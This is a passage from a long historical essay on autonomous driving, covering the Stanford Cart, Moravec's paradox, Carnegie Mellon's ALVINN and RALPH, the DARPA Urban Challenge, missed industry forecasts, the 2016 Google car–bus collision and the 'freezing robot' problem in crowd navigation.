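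Schmidt also asked what reassures us that a man sitting in a parked car is not about to open his door and step out, and how much risk a driver should take to avoid running over a wallet, a dog, or a child. He thought no list of situations would cover more than a small percentage of cases, and no default instruction would suit the rest. Six years later, McCarthy named this the qualification problem. A camera was necessary because other sensors show only that something is there, and a driver has to know what it is. But using the pictures would take almost all of a person's "common sense" knowledge of the world.

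Schmidt concluded from this that nobody can write down how to drive in the way that someone who knows calculus can put that knowledge into a program, because driving is more like *learning* calculus. He reasoned that a program that could learn to drive could learn any other human skill just as well. An automatic car that shared existing roads with ordinary cars would therefore be no simpler to build than one of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, and Schmidt called the expectation of such a car "groundless".

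Schmidt was wrong about that, at least for cars with a limited operating domain. Driverless taxis share streets with ordinary traffic, and their driving software cannot learn calculus. He assumed that a machine would have to learn as generally as people do, but engineers have since built many programs that learn one skill from many examples and are useless at anything else. Careful driving also removes some of his dilemmas. A car that takes bends slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see does not need to identify what is in the box, though it may hold up traffic while it waits.

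Some of his argument has held up better. Modern driving software relies on recorded examples, which fits his claim that nobody could write down how to drive as a set of rules. He also recommended systems in which a computer does the routine work and a human supervisor makes the occasional difficult judgement. He had in mind planetary rovers and industrial vehicles, which can be overly cautious without doing harm and can wait for an answer. Driverless taxis with remote assistance work in much the same way, so their success does not count entirely against him.

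### Twenty metres in five hours

The Cart had very little funding. Schmidt spent eighteen months building its television transmitter. In October 1973 Moravec, driving by remote control, misjudged the edge of a ramp by a few centimetres and tipped the vehicle over, and battery acid ran into the electronics. A new transmitter cost $4,000, which Moravec reckoned was about ten times what the laboratory had ever spent on the Cart's hardware. McCarthy agreed to pay only after Moravec had demonstrated some computer vision. In a 1974 chronology, Moravec complained that the vehicle's poor state put off students who did not like hardware and turned the others into technicians. McCarthy had estimated that a real programme would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the Cart is weak evidence of what the methods of the 1970s could have achieved with proper funding.

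Moravec wanted the Cart to find its way around obstacles. He first tried to work out distances from how objects shifted in the picture as the Cart rolled forward, but the program got the wrong answer 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Even at 10 per cent, the Cart had only about a 12 per cent chance of getting through twenty steps without an error. He then noticed that his pet lizards swayed their heads from side to side before pouncing on a fly, so he mounted the camera on a slider and took pictures from several positions while the Cart stood still. The program picked out distinctive features, matched them between pictures, calculated their distances and added them to a map. It then planned a path round the obstacles, moved the Cart forward one metre and started again.

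The Cart took ten to fifteen minutes to travel each metre. Moravec reports that it completed several 20-metre indoor courses, each in about five hours, swerving round obstacles three or four times. In one 1979 run, it crossed a room full of chairs. It moved hundreds of times slower than in Schmidt's line-following, despite a faster computer, because finding obstacles anywhere in a scene takes far more work than finding one line.

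The outdoor run went worse. The Cart got round two obstacles but hit a third. Bright surfaces next to dark shadows made the pictures poor, and the shadows moved as the Cart crept forward. The sun's direction changes by about 15 degrees an hour, so the tip of a metre-long shadow can shift by around five centimetres between stops. The program assumed that the features it tracked were fixed to the ground. According to Moravec, it had located most of the relevant obstacles correctly at the start, but then lost track of the Cart's position and entered later sightings in the wrong places on the map. He thought sensors that counted wheel turns would almost certainly have saved the run.

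He also had to abandon two short indoor runs because the program failed to detect a fake tree. The program could locate only objects with distinctive features, and a smooth cardboard tree or a clean wall has hardly any.

### Was the computer too slow?

Moravec blamed much of the trouble on the computer. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) he estimated how far a PDP-10 fell short of human vision:

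1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture of a million points. The eye can handle about ten of these a second.
2. The visual part of the brain is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of nerve cells that carries out one simple operation, such as detecting edges. He therefore credited it with a thousand operations on each picture, or 10,000 a second.
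3. A PDP-10 takes at least 10 seconds to perform one such operation on a picture of 256 by 256 points, which means 160 seconds for a million points.
4. 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million, so human vision is 1.6 million times faster.

He then divided his estimate by about ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture, and arrived at the equivalent of 100,000 PDP-10s. The shakiest step is the second, where he assumed that the rest of the visual system works as intensively as the retina.

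In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy replied that even a billion times more computing power might not be enough with the current ideas, and that existing computers might be enough if someone programmed them well. He conceded that the shortest path to AI could still include Moravec's millionfold increase. He also proposed a way to test whether only speed was missing, since a slow computer should then be able to do the job slowly. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about two days, to process one picture as fully as a person does, and a newer model would need nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so by this reasoning he should have had results.

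The Cart's 1979 runs were similar to the test McCarthy asked for, though not quite the same. Given hours to look at a room, the program got the Cart across it, which supports Moravec's view. But it also failed to detect a cardboard tree, and running the same program faster would not have fixed that. Moravec wrote in the introduction to his thesis that an automatic car would need "methods and processing power beyond those now existing".

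Moravec returned to the argument in *Caution! Robot Vehicle!* (1991), a paper in a volume in McCarthy's honour. The title came from a road sign outside the laboratory. Moravec said that McCarthy's intuition had proved right about very many things, but he thought it was wrong about the PDP-10 by more than a few orders of magnitude.

Simple arithmetic favours Moravec. According to Earnest, the PDP-10 Schmidt used executed about 650,000 instructions a second. At ten pictures a second, it could execute about one instruction for each of the 65,536 points in a 256 by 256 picture, and a car going 30 miles an hour would travel 1.3 metres between pictures. Schmidt needed so little computation because he knew roughly where the line would be and ignored the rest of the picture. A car cannot ignore most of the picture when it has to detect children, who may appear anywhere. Moravec later wrote in *Ripples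 and Puddles* that the view that existing hardware was sufficient might seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing".

### Moravec's paradox

The observation now called Moravec's paradox is that machines have more trouble with skills people find easy, such as seeing and moving about, than with skills people find hard, such as arithmetic and chess. Moravec's explanation is that animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years and have evolved large, efficient nervous systems for it. Abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it, so matching them takes much less computing power.

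Schmidt had partly noticed this when he contrasted driving with calculus, but he thought the problem was that nobody could write the program. Moravec (1998) estimated in *Power and Presence* that hardware would need to run at 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do the work of the retina and 100 million MIPS to do the work of the whole brain. The computer that drove the Cart around its obstacles ran at about 2.5 MIPS.

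Later progress broadly fits his account. Computers for research robots stayed near 1 MIPS for decades, then rose quickly through 10 and 100 to 1,000 MIPS (Moravec 2003). According to his caption to *Five CMU Navlabs* (1998), a photograph of Carnegie Mellon University's experimental vehicles, computing power rose from 1 to 100 MIPS between 1986 and 1996, and top speed rose from 1 metre a second to 150 kilometres an hour. Software also improved over those ten years, so faster computers don't explain all of the gain in speed. The fast driving was also on motorways with people aboard, which is much easier than what McCarthy's chauffeur would have to do.

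Chipmakers now rate the computers in self-driving cars at hundreds of trillions of simple operations a second. These operations are not equivalent to PDP-10 instructions, but on a rough comparison the cars have more than a hundred million times the computing power that McCarthy thought sufficient. Driving may require less than this, since engineers tend to use whatever power they can get, but it is still very hard to believe that a PDP-10 would have been enough. By the 1990s McCarthy was less certain, and wrote in one of his bracketed notes that "maybe" it could have been done.

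Moravec's own forecasts were too early. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) he recalls thinking in 1974 that an Apollo-scale effort could match the brain's computing power in about ten years. By the end of the decade he expected it to take twenty years, and by the mid-1980s he had moved the date for an affordable machine to between 2020 and 2030. McCarthy was also right that computing power alone would not be enough. The neural networks that now recognise pedestrians and cyclists depend on learning methods that the Cart did not use, although they would have been impractical on the computers of 1979.

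More computing power helps a car see Schmidt's box and measure how it moves. The car also needs knowledge about wind, boxes and children to work out that a box rocking in a light wind may have a child inside. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy said that representing such common-sense knowledge was still an unsolved problem, or at best a partly solved one.

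## Long-distance demonstrations and missed deadlines, 1995 to 2020

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Todd Jochem, a doctoral student there, crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that could steer itself. The computer steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2 per cent. The two men worked the throttle and brakes, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *No Hands Across America!*

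They had very little money. In Crowe's *Back to the Future* (2015), Jochem recalls that the parts supplier Delco saved the 1990 Pontiac from a scrapheap, that the van's equipment and software cost under $20,000, and that selling T-shirts for $10 each helped pay for food and hotels.

In Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), Pomerleau recalls that in 1995 the researchers were saying fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away, which meant 2005 to 2015. In 2015 he thought commercial vehicles were probably another five or ten years off, and that the old prediction "wasn't that far off". His second forecast was right if Waymo's 2020 Phoenix service counts despite its small operating domain. Most later forecasters were less accurate.

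### How the vans found the road

Carnegie Mellon had been building self-driving vehicles, called Navlabs, since 1986. Pomerleau's first steering program for them was ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network). A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights until the inputs produce the right outputs. ALVINN's input was a camera picture shrunk to 30 by 32 points. The 960 points fed five intermediate units, which fed 30 output units, each standing for a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. The network had 960 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 4,950 connections, very few by modern standards.

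Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes how it learned from a human driver in about five minutes:

1. A person drives along the road at about 4 miles an hour, while the computer records the camera picture and the steering direction.
2. The software makes 14 extra copies of each picture, shifted sideways in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrects the steering direction for each. A person who drives well never shows the network how to get back to the middle of the road, and the shifted pictures supply the missing lesson.
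3. The 15 pictures replace 15 others in a stock of 200. The stock keeps some variety in the training, because a network that saw only a long straight would forget how to take bends.
4. The program adjusts the weights and starts again with a new picture, about 50 times in all.

ALVINN could then drive at 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had never encountered. This generalisation was local, and Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt track, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. Each drove for up to half a mile before it came to the end of the road or a difficult junction. Pomerleau's earlier paper, *ALVINN*, explains that at a fork the network could favour both branches at once, making its steering swing between them. The picture alone could not determine the right branch, which depends on where the driver wants to go.

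In early 1995 Pomerleau dropped ALVINN and wrote RALPH (Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler), which steered the van across America using a fixed procedure. *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) and the patent *System and method for estimating lateral position* describe this procedure. RALPH converts the camera picture into a view from overhead and looks for the curve along which the visible features line up most sharply. It straightens the picture along that curve, adds up the brightness of each column, and compares the resulting profile with a stored one for a car in the middle of its lane. The shift needed to match the two profiles shows how far off centre the car is.

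RALPH could follow any feature that ran parallel to the road, including ruts, oil stains and the edge of the tarmac. It even used the position of the car ahead, though only to help locate the lane. It sometimes failed on new tarmac without markings, in low sun or in shadows, and one of the researchers then had to take the wheel.

### Munich to Odense

In November 1995 Ernst Dickmanns's group at the military university in Munich sent a car more than 1,600 kilometres to Odense in Denmark. Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* describes the trip partly as a response to the American one. The German car controlled its speed as well as its steering, using black-and-white cameras, and reached 180 kilometres an hour on an empty stretch of autobahn. It drove itself about 95 per cent of the way. Its longest uninterrupted run was about 160 kilometres, and five runs exceeded 100 kilometres.

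The car also changed lanes more than 400 times, but only when the safety driver told it to, because it had no view to the rear. He therefore handled the part of driving that involves other people, such as judging whether a driver coming up behind would make room. At top speed he also watched for distant obstacles.

The group wanted its next system to use colour, because German roadworks have yellow lines beside the usual white ones. Drivers have to follow the yellow lines, an exception that a black-and-white camera cannot pick up. Above all, the group wanted the system to detect its own errors at every level, from finding edges in a picture to assessing the situation. McCarthy had complained that expert systems lacked much the same ability.

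### What 98 per cent means

The share of a journey that a car steers itself does not determine how often a person has to take over. On a journey where the car steered itself for 98.2 per cent of the distance, a person steered the remaining 52 miles. If the average stretch by hand was one mile long, somebody took the wheel 52 times, or about once every 55 miles. If it was five miles long, somebody did so about ten times, or once every 270 miles.

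Human drivers have serious crashes far less often. Government Technology put the number of highway accidents in the United States at 6.5 million a year, and Thorpe and his co-authors put deaths at 40,000. Americans drove roughly 2.5 trillion miles a year in the mid-1990s, so:

- 2.5 trillion ÷ 6.5 million ≈ 385,000 miles per accident
- 2.5 trillion ÷ 40,000 ≈ 62 million miles per death

A takeover every 55 miles is about 7,000 times as frequent as accidents are for human drivers. Most of the takeovers did not prevent a crash, because the van might have found its lane again or drifted harmlessly onto the shoulder. But even if only one in a hundred did, an unattended van would have crashed about 70 times as often as a human driver. The driving was also mostly on motorways, and people controlled the speed and the brakes, so they handled most of what involved other traffic.

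The percentage can also hide progress. In 2015 a car built by the parts supplier Delphi went 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York and drove itself 99 per cent of the time. That was little more than the 1995 car had managed, but the Delphi car also controlled its own speed, and Fox Business' *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip with almost no hands* describes just two interventions. If there were no others, that is one every 1,700 miles. One came where traffic was weaving about in roadworks, and the other when the car would not move into a busy left lane. Other drivers were at least part of the problem both times, whereas in 1995 it had been paint and sunlight.

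### San Diego's Demo '97

The American government still favoured automated highways. A 1991 law authorised $650 million over six years to develop them and called for an automated road or test track by 1997, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The National Automated Highway System That Almost Was*. Congress provided no research money until 1995, Thorpe and his co-authors write, but the Department of Transportation still wanted its demonstration on time.

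In August 1997, a consortium that included General Motors, Carnegie Mellon and the University of California at Berkeley held a demonstration of automated driving on 7.6 miles of car-pool lane near San Diego. Berkeley's PATH programme ran eight Buicks in a "platoon", 6.5 metres apart at motorway speed. The cars steered by magnets buried every 1.4 metres, much as RCA had planned for its cars to steer by a cable. The tight spacing was partly a safety measure, because a car that fails so close to its neighbour will hit it before their speeds differ much. Engineers also hoped to fit two or three times as many cars into a lane.

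Carnegie Mellon's "free agents", two cars and two city buses, needed no magnets. They used cameras and radar to keep their lanes, change lanes and avoid an orange construction barrel. Carnegie Mellon planned to detect obstacles, while PATH planned to keep them off the road with barriers and inspections of vehicles' loads.

Thorpe and colleagues say openly that they arranged the run so that lane changes would be easy when the script called for them, and that simulated traffic blocked the next lane for the final emergency stop. Jim Rillings of the consortium told The Independent that the ride was exciting for about 15 seconds and "then it gets really dull".

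The consortium meant to have its system running by 2002, according to The Independent. Government Technology reported a goal of public use by 2020. Neither happened, and the federal government withdrew its support soon after the demonstration. Dick Bishop, who managed the government's research on automation, had said in his opening remarks to the *First International Workshop on Vehicle-Highway Automation* (Bishop 1997) that Demo '97 had "instilled a new vision for the transportation profession".

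### The DARPA Urban Challenge

The next demonstrations were races. In 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, offered a prize for a driverless run across the desert, and the best vehicle travelled about seven miles. The next year five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. On 3 November 2007 DARPA held the contest on the streets of a disused air base in Victorville, California.

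DARPA counted 89 applicants for its Urban Challenge, while *2007 Urban Challenge*, by Princeton's team, PAVE, gives 86. DARPA visited 53 of the teams and invited 35 to a qualifying event. Eleven cars started the final and six finished. Each car had up to six hours to drive about 60 miles under California's traffic code, sharing the roads with the other robots and, according to New Atlas, about 50 cars with human drivers. Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won the $2 million first prize. It took just over four hours and averaged 14 miles an hour, according to Electronic Design.

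The cars had to merge, park, overtake, and take their turn at junctions. The course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. DARPA gave the teams a digital map of the roads a day in advance, and a person in a chase vehicle followed each car and could stop it by radio.

Midway through the race, MIT's car, Talos, collided with Cornell's car, Skynet. The two teams investigated together, and Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, in *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened*, reconstruct the crash from both cars' records:

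1. Skynet began to turn at a junction and braked for an obstacle that did not exist, because its software had misread the sensor data. It reversed, moved forward and stopped again.
2. Talos should have queued behind Skynet's chase vehicle. A bug had made the lane three metres too wide on its internal map, so it drove round instead.
3. Talos then pulled out to pass Skynet. Its software treated anything slower than 3 metres a second as a fixed object, and Skynet was standing still.
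4. Skynet's software found a clear path and moved off at about 1.5 metres a second. It had ignored Talos, which was outside the lane boundaries that Skynet was using.
5. Talos turned in to line up with the road ahead, and the cars touched at walking pace.

MIT had set the limit as high as 3 metres a second because stationary objects often seem to move when the car's own viewpoint changes. As a result, Talos could not distinguish a car about to move off from a concrete barrier. People can tell the two apart, and they avoid driving across the front of an occupied car even when it is stationary. Earlier in the race, Skynet had stopped in the wrong lane, and the driver of another robot's chase vehicle drove up onto the kerb to keep clear of it, although he had room to pass on the road. DARPA's traffic drivers had no one in the robots to make eye contact with, so they began watching the front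 wheels to predict what the robots would do.

Fletcher and colleagues also found a problem with rules. Talos stayed in its lane as it braked, though crossing the line might have been better. Staying in lane matters mostly because of oncoming traffic, and this road was one-way. A human driver would probably have swerved over the line without thinking about it.

The robots had seven recorded collisions or close calls with each other in six hours, two of which were collisions. Eleven cars driving at most 60 miles each covered at most 660 miles, so the robots hit each other at least once every 330 miles. These were very minor bumps of the kind that rarely get into accident statistics, but 330 miles is still far short of 385,000. DARPA nevertheless called the six finishes "an astounding feat" that had proved something to the world about autonomous driving in cities.

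### The forecasts of 2012 to 2019

Google started its own car project in 2009 and hired people from the leading teams, including Chris Urmson, who had been director of technology for Boss. Google soon began to forecast dates for self-driving cars, and carmakers and taxi companies then did the same. Few forecasters used the SAE levels, so most of the levels in this table are interpretations.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Level meant | Outcome |
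|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012 | One could "count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people experienced the cars | 4, probably | By late 2017 some Phoenix residents could ride with a test driver present. Driverless rides for the public came in 2020 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | September 2013 | "90 per cent of miles driven within three years" | 2 or 3 | Missed. In 2016 Teslas could steer themselves under supervision, mainly on motorways |
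| Chris Urmson, Google | March 2015 | His 11-year-old son would be old enough for a licence in four and a half years, and the team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" | 4 or 5 | Missed. In late 2019 a few people in the Phoenix suburbs could take driverless rides |
| Elon Musk | December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | 5, apparently | Missed. Tesla was selling a level 2 system |
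| Elon Musk | January 2016 | In about two years, an owner could summon a car from "anywhere connected by land & not blocked by borders" | 5, or close to it | Missed |
| Ford | August 2016 | A "fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation in 2021" | 4 | Missed. Argo AI, which was developing the system, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Autonomous cars would provide "the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | 4 | Missed. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
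| Elon Musk | October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch" | A demonstration of 4 or 5 | It did not take place in 2017 |
| Elon Musk | April 2019 | "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year" | 4 or 5 | Missed. About 30 cars began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025, with a Tesla employee in the front seat |

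Brin's forecast came closest, since its wording did not rule out a person at the wheel. Urmson's was more of a pledge than a forecast, and he soon became more careful. In March 2016 he said at the South by Southwest festival that the wait might be three years or thirty, depending on the place, and that places with good weather and easy roads would come first. Waymo opened its service in sunny suburban Arizona four and a half years later.

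The misses in the table are fairly typical. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, formerly of MIT, keeps a list of 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks 2026), he reports that 18 had come due and that none had come true, even late. Brooks chose the forecasts himself and judges them strictly, but the record is still poor.

### The sceptics

Many specialists disagreed at the time. Steven Shladover, a founder of the PATH programme that ran the Buicks in San Diego, wrote in *Scientific American* in 2016 that cars able to drive in every situation would not arrive until 2075, though he expected more limited systems much sooner. He often pointed out that American drivers have a fatal crash only about once in three million hours of driving, or more than 300 years nonstop. Gill Pratt, head of Toyota's research institute, said in January 2017 that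 nobody in the industry was close to level 5.

Jochem had doubts too. In Lindahl's *Where autonomous vehicles will go next* (2026), he says that five years earlier he would never have pressed "go" in a city, because he knew all the hard problems, but that watching the cars work changed his mind. He still expects odd cases. For example, people in Pittsburgh reserve parking spaces in winter by putting a chair in them, a custom that residents understand at once but a car has to learn.

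Brooks went further than most sceptics by giving dates. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions, most of them in the form "no earlier than" a given date, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) explains that he was reacting to hype and to the fears and hopes people based on it.

| Brooks's prediction for the United States | No earlier than | Position on 1 January 2026 |
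|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Correct, unless the Phoenix suburbs count as a major city |
| Such taxis in 10 major cities, over wider areas, in cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Correct. Waymo was in five cities, with cars used only as taxis |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo had promised five more cities for 2026 |
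| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere a passenger likes, within part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service looks like this, eight years early |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts | 2035 | Open |

Brooks says that overall he was a little too optimistic. The form of his predictions helped him, because "no earlier than 2035" remains correct even if the technology is never built. Such a prediction is wrong if the technology arrives sooner, as arguably happened in San Francisco. Brooks disputes this, arguing that Waymo's service is not what everyone had expected in 2018 because its cars rely on remote assistance.

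Brooks's best evidence is an incident outside his house, on a steep San Francisco street, in November 2025. A delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot load from a lorry, and an empty Waymo coming down the hill kept trying to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards the car three times to make it back off. He writes that any human driver would have seen what was going on and turned round. The car eventually turned, pausing halfway, and he infers that a person had told it where to go.

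This is a good example of missing common sense, but the prediction was still wrong, because a car can have remote assistance and still be driverless. The assistance costs money and may limit how fast the service can grow, but passengers were crossing San Francisco in cars with an empty driver's seat long before 2032. Brooks has since scored every prediction dated before 2030, and 19 remain.

Other sceptics also claimed too early that they had been proved right. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described doubters as "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered driverless taxis off the streets. The order applied only to one company, Cruise, and Waymo kept expanding.

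### Why the dates were wrong

One obvious explanation is that people extrapolated from demonstrations. Between 2004 and 2007 the best robots went from seven miles of desert to a whole morning in traffic, so ordinary streets would have seemed close. But the organisers of a demonstration choose the road and the day and have somebody ready to take over, while a taxi service has to cope with whatever turns up. Urmson had helped to win the Urban Challenge and may have generalised too far from it. Shladover, however, drew nearly the opposite conclusion even though his own programme had staged the platoon, so seeing an impressive demonstration did not always make people overconfident.

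Vague definitions are a weaker explanation for the missed deadlines. According to Smithsonian magazine, perhaps the biggest problem with the 1991 law was that it never clearly defined a "fully automated highway system". Brooks notes that "self-driving car" used to mean a car that a family could own, and now means a taxi. Such vagueness makes it hard to judge whether a forecast failed, but it doesn't cause the failure. Ford specified a level of automation, a year and a type of service, and still missed its deadline.

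Competition for investment fits the timing better. General Motors bought Cruise in March 2016 for a reported $1 billion, and Ford's and Lyft's forecasts came within six months. A company that had said "perhaps in the 2030s" that summer would have had trouble raising money or hiring engineers. Tesla also had customers to persuade. From October 2016 it charged buyers for a full self-driving option before the software existed, and Brooks says many of them paid because of the prospect that the car could earn money as a taxi. Money can't fully explain the optimism, because Pomerleau and Jochem were also somewhat too optimistic in 1995, when they had only T-shirts to sell, though their range of 10 to 20 years was much more cautious than Musk's two. Pratt is also a counterexample, because he was cautious even though Toyota had cars to sell and investors to please.

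The historian Peter Norton takes the commercial explanation furthest. In *Autonorama* (2021), he argues that companies were selling the promise of a future without crashes or traffic jams. He traces this promise through four episodes roughly a generation apart, from General Motors' Futurama of 1939 to the driverless cars of the 2010s, with Demo '97 as part of the third. In his account, each display made people dissatisfied with the present and willing to keep paying for cars and roads, even if the future never arrived. When a date passed, companies used newer technology to renew the promise, while cheaper remedies such as buses, trains and safe places to walk remained neglected. Marcia Lowe of the Worldwatch Institute made a related complaint in the *Washington Post* in 1993, writing that smart cars and highways might worsen the problems they were meant to solve and that nobody was organising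 against them.

Norton is persuasive about why the promise keeps coming back. Tesla's prepaid option fits his thesis almost perfectly, and Bishop's pleasure at having instilled a "new vision", even though no automated highway followed, fits it well. But companies also spent heavily on trying to keep the promise, which they would have had little reason to do if the promise were all they were selling. General Motors put more than $10 billion into Cruise before giving up, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on Argo AI. Alphabet kept funding Waymo through years of missed dates until it had a working taxi service.

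## The Google car that expected a bus to yield, 2016

On 14 February 2016, one of Google's test cars drove into the side of a bus in Mountain View, the company's home town. The car was going slower than most people walk, and the collision injured nobody. Chris Urmson signed the accident report for the California Department of Motor Vehicles a few weeks before he told a festival audience that self-driving cars might take three years or thirty. According to KQED's *Slow and curious video shows how self driving Google car hit bus*, this was the first crash in which Google acknowledged a mistake by its car. The fleet had covered perhaps 500,000 miles on nearby streets since September 2014.

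Crowe (2016), in *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident*, quotes the accident report's narrative, and Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016) gives Google's own account. The two agree on what happened:

1. The car, a Lexus, was heading east in the right-hand lane of El Camino Real, a boulevard with three lanes each way. It signalled a right turn into Castro Street, where the light was red.
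2. The lane was wide enough for two lines of traffic. The car moved over to the kerb and began to pass the vehicles waiting to go straight on.
3. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path, and it stopped.
4. The light turned green and the traffic on its left moved off.
5. After a few cars had gone by, the Lexus began to angle back towards the centre of the lane at just under 2 miles an hour. A bus was coming up from behind at about 15.
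6. The test driver saw the bus in the left-hand mirror and thought it would slow down or stop. About three seconds later, the left front of the Lexus hit the bus's right side.

The Lexus had to be towed, and its radar unit was wedged between the bus's doors. Police did not come to the scene, and Consumer Watchdog noted that the report assigned no fault.

At the time of the incident, the car was moving to the kerb, a manoeuvre Google had added only a few weeks earlier. A car waiting to turn right in the middle of a wide lane holds up everyone behind it, so human drivers pull over to let them pass. Google wanted its cars to respect "the spirit of the road" as well as the traffic code.

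### Three seconds on El Camino Real

The Lexus had detected the bus. Its software predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead of it.

The bus could easily have done so. At 15 miles an hour it covered 6.7 metres a second, so it was about 20 metres back when the test driver made the same judgement. If the bus driver had taken one second to react, 13 metres would have remained. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of about 1.7 metres per second squared (6.7² ÷ 26.6). Standing passengers would notice that, but it is much gentler than an emergency stop.

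The manoeuvre depended on the prediction that the bus would slow, because the car otherwise had no room. KQED reports that the gap between the bus and the vehicle in front was not much more than a car's length. A six-metre gap passes a fixed point in 0.9 seconds at the bus's speed, and the Lexus moved about 80 centimetres in that time.

Engineers call predicting what other road users intend to do *intention prediction*. The software predicted that the bus driver would react to the Lexus. Assuming the bus would keep its speed and direction would have been simpler and given the right answer. The driver was looking at a car that had signalled right and then stopped at the kerb, and neither account mentions a signal to the left. Google supposed that he expected the car to stay there, which seems likely.

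The collision is weak evidence that computers lack common sense, because the human test driver also expected the bus to yield. Google fairly called it the kind of misunderstanding that human drivers have every day. It is less clear why the car kept going, and Google did not explain why it still predicted that the bus would yield when the bus wasn't slowing down. At under 2 miles an hour, the car could have stopped within centimetres at any time during those three seconds. A careful human driver would have edged out, seen that the bus wasn't braking, and waited.

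Afterwards, Google's engineers ran the incident and thousands of variations through a simulator. They changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than smaller ones. The correction was sensible, but size is only a rough guide to whether a driver will yield. A bus driver keeps going for reasons such as a timetable and standing passengers, and a refuse lorry of the same size stops every few metres. If a Google car later waited for a bus, that would also be weak evidence of generalisation in Chollet's sense, because engineers had supplied the knowledge.

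### Why a cautious car can freeze

Google could instead have programmed its cars to assume that nobody will ever make room. The Lexus would then have waited at the sandbags until the lane was clear, perhaps for half a minute, but in heavy traffic the lane may never be clear.

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) called the general version of this the "freezing robot" problem. When a robot's surroundings become crowded enough, its planning software classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive manoeuvres, although a usable path typically exists.

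Trautman (2013) proved in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that even perfect forecasts of how each person will move do not guarantee a robot a free path through a crowd. Suppose the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk, and nothing it does will change their paths. It has to fit into whatever space they leave. Each extra person takes up more of a fixed area, so the robot's best path keeps getting worse, as measured by its length plus penalties for collisions, and in a dense enough crowd no free path remains. Many researchers had blamed uncertainty, which does make the problem worse. If a program predicts each person's movements separately, the region where each might be grows the further ahead it looks, until the regions cover the floor.

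This can happen even when there is plenty of space. For example, three people, each 60 centimetres wide, might walk abreast down a corridor 3 metres wide, leaving four gaps of 30 centimetres. A robot coming the other way is also 60 centimetres wide. The gaps add up to twice the width it needs, but none of them is wide enough, so a robot that perfectly predicts three people walking straight ahead will stop. If two people next to each other each move 20 centimetres away from the other, the gap between them grows to 70 centimetres and the robot can pass. People make room for each other like this all the time, usually without noticing.

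Trautman compares three ways of modelling the encounter. Here *f* is the other people's future paths, *f*<sub>R</sub> is the robot's path, and *z* is everything observed so far.

| What the program estimates | Who gets priority | Likely result in a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| *p*(*f* \| *z*): the people's paths, ignoring the robot | The people | The robot freezes |
| *p*(*f* \| *z*, *f*<sub>R</sub>): the people's paths, given the path the robot has picked | The robot | The robot pushes in, expecting everyone to give way |
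| *p*(*f*<sub>R</sub>, *f* \| *z*): all the paths together | Nobody | Everyone gives way a little |

Trautman says the version with the robot in charge would produce an obnoxious and potentially dangerous robot. The Google car's prediction about the bus was a mild case of this. Its software allowed for a response to the car's own move but overestimated the chance that the response would be helpful. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021), a paper on crowd navigation, also traces both overcautious and overaggressive robots to planning as if people were obstacles that do not react.

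### Planning and predicting together

Trautman and Krause's remedy estimates all the paths at once. Trautman's thesis develops it as follows:

1. For each person, the program works out a range of likely paths from the positions observed so far and the places that person might be heading for, such as a pizza counter. It uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole smooth curves, which it fits to recordings of people walking. It does the same for the robot and its destination.
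2. It multiplies these separate probabilities together, and then multiplies the result by an interaction factor ψ, which is small for any combination of paths that brings the robot and a person too close:

   *p*(*f*<sub>R</sub>, *f* | *z*) ∝ ψ(*f*<sub>R</sub>, *f*) × *p*(*f*<sub>R</sub> | *z*<sub>R</sub>) × *p*(*f*<sub>1</sub> | *z*<sub>1</sub>) × … × *p*(*f*<sub>n</sub> | *z*<sub>n</sub>)

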